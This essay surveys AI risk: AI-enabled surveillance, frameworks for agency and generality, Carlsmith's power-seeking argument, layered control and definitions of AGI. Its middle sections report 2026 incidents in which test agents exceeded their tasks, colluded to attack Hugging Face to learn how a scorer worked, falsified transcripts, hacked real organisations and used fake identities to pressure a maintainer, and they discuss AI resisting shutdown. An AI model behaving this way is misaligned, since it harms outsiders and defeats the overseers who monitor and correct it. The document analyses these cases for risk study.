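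AI can give governments and companies a less visible kind of power by reducing the number of people whose cooperation they need. A government that wants to watch its critics needs officials to read messages, compile files and make arrests, and a company with a harmful plan needs staff to carry it out. Any of these people can refuse, work slowly, resign or tell a journalist. Replacing them with software saves their wages and also removes their chance to object.

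If one official can monitor 200 people, a government needs 5,000 officials to monitor a million. If an AI system reads everything and passes on only 1 percent of the cases, the government needs only 50. Suppose each official has a 0.1 percent chance per year of exposing the programme, independently of the others.

| Officials | Chance that at least one exposes the programme within a year |
|---|---|
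| 5,000 | 99.3% |
| 50 | 4.9% |

These numbers are invented, but the mechanism does not depend on them. The programme could be lawful throughout, because governments write surveillance laws, and the software could work as intended. The attack model fits this case badly because it counts separate attempts by many people, while here one organisation gains lasting control. A register would be more useful if it tracked how many people must cooperate before the organisation can act, and how many have both the knowledge and the authority to stop it.

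*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes the concentration of power as a systemic risk, meaning one that emerges from AI's place in society without any single actor intending it. That category fits a market in which a few companies slowly pull ahead. But when a government chooses to replace the officials who might resist it, someone intends the concentration of power, so leverage risk is the better description. The paper also lists AI-enabled surveillance, with authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people, as a possible catastrophic risk, which it defines as harm to roughly a tenth of the world's population.

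There is much less evidence that AI lets governments rule with fewer willing helpers than there is for its use in hacking or persuasion. Anthropic has found people using Claude to build systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents, which shows that demand exists but not that any government now rules with fewer willing helpers. A government that uses such a system may also come to depend on the engineers who run it and the company that supplies it, and they can refuse to help too. That check is weaker if the government can run an open-weight model on its own computers.

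### When defenders gain too

The usual objection is that AI helps defenders as well. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, expects people to have personal AI assistants that block manipulative messages much as a spam filter does. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which analyses his reasoning in podcast interviews, reports that he also argues that technological breakthroughs have always produced countermeasures. Anthropic makes a similar case for its own models, which its staff used to analyse the data from the espionage campaign.

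The objection is strong where defenders can find and fix a weakness before attackers use it. A software company can search its own code with the same model a criminal would use, and one repair can protect every customer who installs it. The NCSC's Haigh says the tools to protect organisations against AI-powered attacks already exist.

In the attack model, better defence lowers an attack's chance of success or the damage it does. With 50,000 people able to try, defenders would have to cut the chance of success from 2 percent to 0.2 percent to return the risk to its original level. That may be possible for a well-run bank, but it is much harder for a hospital with old equipment that can't be updated, and attackers can choose the hospital. If nine organisations in ten improve their defences and attackers move to the tenth, the success rate may hardly change.

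Defenders also need to act quickly. Haigh wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. Anthropic found that a group it links to Russian espionage used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware, and to rewrite the malware until it went undetected. A tool that suggests the right update in a minute is of little use to defenders if they take a week to approve it.

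LeCun also expects breakthroughs to spread quickly through the technology industry, so that no single actor keeps a decisive advantage. That is a fair answer to the fear that one company or country will dominate the rest. But if the same abilities spread beyond the industry, more people will be able to attempt an attack, and the risk in the example above depends on how many people can.

Countermeasures developed after the first attack also come too late to prevent some harms. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that people can permanently control superintelligence, argues that society can recover from mistakes in cybersecurity but gets no second chance after an existential catastrophe. His argument concerns superintelligence, but part of it applies to a deliberately released virus, because a vaccine developed after the outbreak cannot help those who have already died.

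Having their own AI protects people least against a government that uses AI on its own population. The state may control the police, the network and the laws on which software people can use, so an AI assistant does not make a citizen its equal. Protection then depends mainly on courts, elections and officials who can still refuse to carry out orders.

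## Risks from general systems that act on their own

An AI agent can depart from what the people in charge want, as Gemini did in Irregular's test. How serious such cases could become depends on the system's agency and its generality, which are easy to confuse. Agency is roughly the extent to which a system pursues a goal by itself, and generality is the range of tasks it can do.

### Agency and generality

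Agency comes in degrees. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four characteristics that increase it:

- Underspecification: people give the system a goal without telling it how to get there.
- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- Goal-directedness: it acts as if its makers had designed it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
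- Long-term planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another, or predicts far ahead.

Someone who compiles a literature review with a search engine types the queries, chooses the papers and takes the notes. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the searching and choosing itself. This saves work, but the person no longer decides which papers matter.

A system can run unattended without being an agent in this sense. Many factory robots, for example, work for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making. Chan and colleagues also distinguish agency from responsibility. They want companies to be responsible for their AI systems in much the same way that an employer can be liable for harm an employee causes.

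The four characteristics leave out generality, or how many kinds of task a system can do. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adds it as a separate dimension, rating systems from 0 to 5 on generality, autonomy (how much a system does without direction), goal complexity, and efficacy. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter to people.

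| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The two language models are old by the standards of 2026, but comparing them still shows that a developer can make a model more agentic by connecting it to tools, without making it more general. The models have the same generality score, and Claude scores higher on everything else, partly because it could use tools such as a web browser. The Waymo car is less general than either but has more autonomy and efficacy, because it drives in real traffic, where nobody can undo a collision.

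In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) sort agents into five levels by how much of the program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the software does next. At the second, the model picks between paths that a person has written, and at the third, it chooses a tool and its inputs. At the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop, and at the fifth, it writes and runs new code. They argue that risk to people rises as users give up control, and that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, which can write and run code beyond limits set in advance.

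That scale helps a developer decide where to keep a person involved, but it doesn't measure how much damage a program can do. A second-level system that opens the gates of a dam could kill people, while a fifth-level system on a computer with no outside connection might only waste electricity. The efficacy score would distinguish these two cases.

Crossing generality with agency gives four kinds of system:

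| | Passive: people act on the output | Active: the system acts itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited** | A model that picks benefit claims for caseworkers to check | A trading program that places its own orders |
| **General** | A question-answering model | An agent that can browse, write code and use other software |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI adviser that recommends trades with one that executes them. Suppose a faulty program picks 600 bad trades a minute and each loses $100. If a person has to approve every trade and can approve two a minute, the firm loses $2,000 in ten minutes, compared with $600,000 if the program places the orders itself. The program can do only one thing, but it is dangerous because it acts quickly and without a person's approval.

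A trading program that acts on its own can lose money only in markets where it has an account. A general agent with the goal of making money could also write to brokers, hire people or break into another firm's computers, so its owner cannot list in advance all the ways it might go wrong. A question-answering model has the same breadth of knowledge, but a person has to act on its answers, so any harm usually counts as application or leverage risk.

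Outsiders often have little information about how developers handle these risks. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), which uses Chan's four characteristics to describe agentic systems, found that developers disclosed a formal safety policy for only 19.4 percent of the systems it covered and reported external safety evaluations for fewer than 10 percent.

### Agents that exceeded their tasks in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit known software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised shared message board, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates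 AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

The agents that tried to cheat had usually received impossible tasks, because the test's makers had not realised that some of the flaws could not be exploited. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a universal way to cheat within four hours. They then concluded that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers. METR found that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put in place the check that the agents were trying to get around.

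Words like "concluded" describe what the models wrote as they worked and what they did next, without implying that they have feelings. What they wrote shows that agents recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway.

They also worked together, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. One agent gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results others could use. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 academic works, lists the ability to coordinate with other agents as an attribute of agentic AI, but Chan's four characteristics and the scales above do not include it. A company that rated each of OpenAI's agents separately would have underestimated what 700 of them could do together.

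The exact numbers are uncertain. METR and its colleague had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, though they say these tools are often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it removed nothing else important to the conclusions without saying so.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software that ran on 15 systems, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

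The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then found a similar problem in its own tests. *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 test runs with seven models, in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

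GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run. The other nine runs with such actions used Mythos 5, about 21 percent of the 43 runs that used it. This rate is unreliable even for this test because the runs influenced one another. Some agents left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that AISI's agents did not break out of their test environment. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. It had also set up some tasks wrongly, so that the agent had reason to think no permitted solution existed. A faulty set-up is an application risk, but it cannot fully explain the agents' behavior, because in some runs they behaved this way even though they had the instructions they needed to solve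 the task as intended. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing firm disclosed further cases on the same day as AISI. These incidents and Irregular's test are good evidence that agents not generally agreed to be AGI can attack outsiders without anyone intending it.

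These cases are poor evidence of how often such behavior occurs in ordinary use. The testers had asked the agents to hack something, and the agents often had fewer safeguards than the public versions. AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. But it warns that developers' internal research can involve the same kind of privileged access, so the danger may be greatest inside the companies that build the models.

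### Carlsmith's argument about power

None of these agents came close to taking over a country, or even a company. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, set out in detail how later ones might do much worse. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion.
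- Agentic planning: they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of how the world works.
- Strategic awareness: that model is good enough to represent what they would gain from having power over people and the world around them.

Carlsmith says that such a system doesn't have to count as "human-level AI", "superintelligence" or "AGI". A system that was better than anyone at hacking and persuasion but very bad at running a kitchen could have all three properties. Readers can therefore assess his argument without agreeing on what AGI means.

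Planning and awareness matter because power is useful for almost any objective. In one of his examples, an AI system runs an electricity grid that is supposed to supply two towns, but because of a flaw in its objective, it supplies only one of them in certain storms. That is harmful, but engineers can take the system off the grid and repair it. If the system could foresee being removed and plan around it, it would have a reason to resist, because it can't supply even one town once it is off the grid. More money and computing power would also help it meet its objective. The idea that very different goals lead to the same search for power and self-preservation is called *instrumental convergence*.

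The full argument has six premises about the period up to 2070. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with the three properties | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
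| 4. Some of those in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent and raised it to more than 10 percent in May 2022. He also found that low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1 to 40 percent, so the total deserves little weight. The estimates for each premise are more useful because they show where people disagree. Someone who accepts all of his figures except the fifth, and puts that at 4 percent, gets a risk of about 0.5 percent.

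The first premise looks stronger now than it did in 2021, because AI has since out-persuaded elite debaters in text and broken into well-defended simulated networks. Few people dispute the sixth, though one could hope that very intelligent systems would discover what is right and act on it. Carlsmith doubts this, arguing that if someone programs a system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't lead it to see that it should try to win. Most of the disagreement is about premises two through five.

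### Bounded services instead of agents

Companies might not need such agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could take the form of many services, each with a bounded task. Carlsmith gives a similar example for a chief executive's work. One system proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. None of these systems has the goal of running the company, and people can do some of the jobs as a check on the rest.

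Carlsmith replies that the combination may plan strategically even if no single part does. Competition would also push companies to remove the people, who would be the slowest part. He admits that claims of the form "humans use this ability for the task, so AI will need it too" have a poor record, and says he would be substantially comforted if systems without planning and awareness proved just as useful.

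So far, companies have wanted agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that Salesforce, a business software company, aimed to deploy one billion of them by the end of 2025. An announced goal shows what a company thinks it can sell, which is the kind of incentive the second premise is about. Drexler could still be right that bounded services would be a safer way to get most of the same benefits.

The attack on Hugging Face is also relevant to his proposal, because hundreds of OpenAI's agents combined even though each had a bounded task. But those agents were general models with narrow instructions. A specialised system that could only classify proteins could not have contributed to the attack. The incident is a reason to distrust limits that exist only in an agent's instructions, but it does little to weaken the case for specialised systems.

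### From a flawed goal to a search for power

The third premise may fail if developers can train systems not to seek power. People plan and understand what power is for, but they do not always seek it. Evolution often rewarded ambition in humans, whereas developers can penalise it in AI systems.

Carlsmith answers that most people don't try to start a billion-dollar company because the effort is rarely worth it, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People may hold back largely because power is hard to get, and it may become easier to get for a system that hacks better than any person. Training can also teach the wrong lesson, since a developer who penalises a system for lying might end up with one that avoids only the lies people would detect. But Carlsmith gave this premise only a 40 percent probability, so he thought the problem would more likely than not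 be manageable.

The 2026 incidents include several behaviours he lists as possible power-seeking, such as hacking, misleading people and coordinating with other AI systems without permission. This makes the third premise somewhat more plausible, because developers presumably did not want their models to behave this way but had not managed to prevent it through training.

The incidents do not show that any system has lasting goals. METR links the Hugging Face attack to the agents' efforts to get a passing score, and AISI says its agents acted to solve the challenge they were given. Carlsmith's more worrying scenario, in which a system behaves well during testing so that people will release it and seeks power later, requires an aim that extends beyond the test. An agent that cheats to pass has shown persistence, which is already dangerous when it can reach other people's computers, but its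 aim may end with the task.

Knowing what the agents understood about their situation would also help. One precondition of Carlsmith's argument, according to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), is that some systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. AISI cannot yet say when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or to what extent it believed the situation was fictional. If the agent thought the maintainer was a character in an exercise, its deception is weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew were real, though the maintainer was in just as much danger.

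Transcripts alone may not show what caused the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to rerun the models in similar situations and search the training data for similar incidents. They could also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. If removing tests that reward cheating made the behaviour disappear, the cause would look more like a bad habit that developers can correct.

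### Whether warnings are enough

Even if some systems seek power, people may notice early and stop using them. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher whom Carlsmith quotes, expects smaller failures to appear well before catastrophic ones if progress is gradual. Developers would then have time to work on solutions, and would presumably stop building systems that kept failing horribly. This is the best reason to doubt the fourth premise, since $1 trillion of damage would require people to miss or ignore many earlier warnings.

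Carlsmith expects such "warning shots" too, but thinks they could fail to prevent the damage. Knowing about a problem does not solve it. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, for example, and emissions are still a problem. Some companies or governments will also accept more risk than others. More capable systems may also be better at predicting which attempts people will catch, in which case recorded failures would become rarer even if the underlying problem remained.

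The events of summer 2026 partly support both sides. OpenAI let outside investigators in, and AISI stopped its tests within about an hour of discovering the problem and is now adding monitoring that can block an agent as it acts. But the behaviour had begun three days before AISI noticed it. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. If an institute whose job is to study dangerous AI can fall behind, ordinary companies probably will too.

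One of the Hugging Face investigators, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That forecast seems too pessimistic, because several organisations disclosed incidents within weeks of one another. The concern behind it is harder to dismiss, because people can't work out how many attempts they missed by counting the ones they caught.

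### Capability, power and layers of control

The fifth premise goes from serious damage to the permanent loss of human power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the reasoning behind it. They argue that capability does not by itself bring power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. A system that can design a better factory would still need people to give it money, equipment and authority, and they would be unlikely to do so before it had proved reliable in less important work.

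Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that safety need not depend on a model having the right goals. Engineers already have other ways to control unreliable components. They can give a system only the permissions its task requires, monitor and audit what it does, and build in fail-safes that stop it when something goes wrong. An agent would have to get past all of these layers, and people can improve each one without solving the problem of the model's goals.

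Carlsmith agrees with part of this. He points out that an AI system seeking power might need computing resources, money, factories or human helpers, that large projects are hard to hide, and that people would have their own AI systems to help them respond. But he disagrees about how carefully people will grant access. If a system could quickly design a vaccine during a pandemic, people would face strong pressure to give it whatever it needed. A company that withheld access could also lose to less cautious competitors.

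AISI's incident shows how layered defences can help. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic and shut the runs down, and the project maintainer refused the malicious code. A member of the public who suspected another piece of code opened it in an isolated environment built for the purpose. These people did not all work for the same organisation, and no single mistake by AISI could have disabled all their defences. But AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

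Layered safeguards are much weaker if one trick can defeat several of them. Suppose a company has three layers, each of which stops 90 percent of an agent's harmful attempts. If they fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three. If 2 percent of attempts use a trick that defeats every layer, about 21 in 1,000 get through. Tampering with the records that all three layers rely on would be such a trick, and OpenAI's agents researched it extensively. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

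According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. This counts against relying only on containment, but Narayanan and Kapoor's case for many kinds of control can still hold. The dispute over the fifth premise is then partly a practical question of whether the layers of control fail together. A developer can test this by letting an agent attack all the layers at once in a sealed copy of the developer's systems. If a single falsified record could defeat all three layers, a developer who tested each one separately would still estimate that only one attempt in 1,000 gets through.

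## What counts as AGI or superintelligence

Carlsmith set out his argument about power without deciding what counts as AGI, but most of the public debate starts from the term. On 6 September 2026, three days after OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. The AI researcher Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so, according to Fortune (2026). Huang does have one, because Nvidia made the chips that trained Astra, but that doesn't make him wrong. Whether he is right depends on the definition of AGI, and the best-known definitions measure different things.

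### Reaching goals in any environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without using people as the standard. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they described it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- **Υ(π)** is the universal intelligence of the agent π. An agent here is any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far.
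- **μ** is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess, that answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

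The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit of program length, so simple environments count most. If there were only two environments, with programs of 3 and 5 bits, their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.8 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the complex one would then score about 0.106, while an agent that earns 0.2 in the simple one and 1.0 in the complex one would score about 0.056.

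Nobody can calculate the exact score, because the sum covers infinitely many environments and no general method can find the shortest program for each one. Ruling out a shorter program requires knowing whether it ever produces the right output, and mathematicians have proved that no procedure can settle this for every program. Researchers can estimate the score from a sample of environments, but the estimate depends on which ones they choose.

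The formula also has no cut-off above which an agent counts as AGI, and it ignores how much computing power the agent uses. Fletcher and Khan (2026) value the formula's precision but point out in *Pathways to AGI* that an agent with a high score might still be unworkable in a real institution.

### Outperforming people at work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This ties the term to observable performance, so a system can qualify without being conscious or thinking as people do. The definition leaves out unpaid work, such as caring for a relative, and any mental ability that no employer pays for.

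The charter does not explain how to count "most". Suppose 60 workers earn $20,000 a year each and 40 earn $100,000. A system that outperforms the 60 can do most of the jobs, but those jobs account for only 23 percent of the wages. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, avoids this ambiguity by weighting jobs by money. In his "Economic Turing Test", which Fletcher and Khan describe, an AI agent passes if an employer hires it for a job without knowing that it is an AI. Mann prefers the term "transformative AI", which he would apply once agents pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

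The list of valuable work also changes. If AI makes a task almost free, the work that only people can do becomes a larger share of the economy, and AGI under this definition gets further away. Some forecasters therefore use a fixed list, for example by asking when AI could automate more than 90 percent of the jobs that existed in 2025. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) raises a deeper objection, that economic value is not a cognitive property. A machine can displace a worker because it is cheap, without matching the worker's cognitive abilities.

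Some definitions use financial results alone, rather than the work a system can do. Fletcher and Khan cite leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI set $100 billion in profits as the threshold for AGI. A narrow product could pass that test with enough sales, while a highly capable model would fail if its maker gave it away. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Huang about AI that could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang said AGI by that standard already existed, and added that Fridman had not required the company to keep its value. Fortune notes that few AI researchers accept this definition.

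Surveys of experts use stricter wording. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about two milestones:

- **High-level machine intelligence** exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- **Full automation of labor** exists when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

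The researchers' median estimates gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. The journal edition of the survey, published in October 2025, has the same medians. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, the medians had shifted by 13 and 48 years respectively since the previous survey, a year earlier in 2022.

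The 69 years between the two medians are hard to justify, because machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines, but the survey told respondents to consider only feasibility for both milestones. The gap more likely comes from the wording, since "task" may make people imagine a single task and "occupation" a whole career. This sensitivity to wording is a reason to treat both dates as very rough.

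### Levels of performance and generality

Google describes AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, while Microsoft's description refers to all tasks. Fletcher and Khan ask which humans these definitions mean, since AI could be compared with the best person at each task, an average person or someone chosen at random.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines AGI more precisely. It rates performance against adults who have the relevant skill, so a translation system is compared with translators, not with people who speak only one language. It also separates performance from generality.

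| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early language program | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
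| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

To earn a general rating at a given performance level, a system has to reach that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Autonomy is rated on a separate scale, so a system can be highly capable while people still direct each step. "Competent AGI" comes closest to what most people have meant by AGI.

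The percentiles are less precise than they look because the framework has no fixed set of tasks. A system that reaches the 50th percentile on 60 of 100 tasks and fails the other 40 completely qualifies as competent on that list, but another evaluator could choose a list on which it fails most tasks. Morris and colleagues described what a good set of tests would need and left others to build it.

### Learning new skills

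François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to measuring intelligence by performance. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the new tasks differ from familiar ones. If two programs play a game equally well, but one needed 100 practice games and the other 10 million, the first is more intelligent in Chollet's sense. Developers can make a system skilled at a task by giving it enough training data, so skill alone is weak evidence of how the system would handle something new.

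Chollet co-founded ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a series of tests called ARC-AGI. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an AGI could acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human. The latest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things.

This approach gives little weight to useful knowledge. A medical model that has already learned the textbooks may be more valuable than one that learns quickly but has not read them. Aguilera Briones reports another criticism, that the tests may measure aptitude for a particular kind of puzzle. Chollet's supporters reply that the puzzles are diverse and easy for people, so failing them points to a real weakness.

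### Ten parts of human cognition

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its measure starts from tests that psychologists use on people and uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities based on about a century of test results. Each of ten domains is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

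| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it. Someone who used such a model for help with calculus every day for a month could still have to explain the course to it again each morning.

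Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave physical skills and specialised professional knowledge out of their score, and they say it does not directly predict automation. For example, a system could score 100 and still be unable to replace an electrician, while one that scored 57 could already do much of a translator's work.

The total also depends on how one averages. Under an ordinary average, a system could score 90 without being able to store any new memory at all. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, therefore uses a family of averages that punish weak domains:

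AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p),

where s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores and p sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. For a system with scores of 90 and 10 in two domains, the three averages are 50, 30 and 18.

Fourati averages the results for p from −1 to 1. This gives GPT-5 a score of 24 percent and GPT-4 a score of 7 percent, compared with 58 and 27 percent under an ordinary average. Fourati's figure of 58 percent is one point above the published total. He thinks his method better reflects human intelligence, since a severe weakness in memory can limit everything else a person does.

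The idea is reasonable, but the number 24 is sensitive to how zeros are handled. A single zero score makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a very small constant. GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 percent depends on that constant, and would double if the constant were a thousand times larger, even though the model's abilities would be the same.

### Definitions of superintelligence

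In an early definition from 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines its subject as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom distinguishes three forms:

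- **Speed superintelligence** can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. One of his examples is a simulated brain that runs 10,000 times as fast as a biological one and could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Four hours would give it about four and a half years of thinking time.
- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system.
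- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. More time or more helpers would not let a person match it, much as a chimpanzee with extra time would not learn to prove theorems.

In DeepMind's framework, artificial superintelligence is the highest level of general AI, at which a system outperforms all humans at a wide range of tasks. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, refers to AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It calls for a ban on developing such AI until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can do so safely and controllably. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) reports that the statement has more than 133,000 signatories.

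These definitions sound alike, but a system can meet one and not another. A system slightly better than the best person at everything would reach DeepMind's top level but would not meet Good's requirement that it "far surpass" any person. A simulation of an average mind running at 10,000 times normal speed would be a speed superintelligence, but it might never write a better symphony than the best composers could.

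It is also unclear whether "all humans" means each person separately or everyone together. A system might design aircraft better than any single engineer but worse than a manufacturer with 10,000 engineers. This difference matters for the risk of losing control, because people would probably resist such a system through companies and governments rather than individually.

### Measuring above the human level

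Comparing an AI system with people works well while the system is below or near human level. For example, it might rank 40th in a group of 100. But once it outperforms everyone, its rank stays the same however much it improves. A system that is barely better than the best person and one that is a thousand times better both outperform 100 percent of people.

Tests have a similar ceiling. 吴 (2026) reports in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (roughly, "What would it take for AGI to have really arrived?") that Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. A future model can improve on that by 2.4 points at most, so the test could hardly distinguish a model that is slightly better at mathematics from one that is vastly better. Testers can write harder problems, but they eventually need problems that no person can solve.

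Ability beyond the human level can be measured in some domains, such as chess. Chess programs long ago became too strong for people, but they can still play one another, and the results show which is stronger and by how much. This works because the rules determine who won, so it doesn't extend to questions such as which of two economic policies is wiser, where no rule determines the answer.

People may also lose the ability to judge the answers. Rost makes this point about government, where political theory assumes that rulers and the people they rule have roughly comparable minds. One theory holds that people can accept an authority whose reasoning they don't understand if it has a good track record. But they must still be able to assess that record, and Rost argues that it is doubtful they could when the authority is far more capable than they are.

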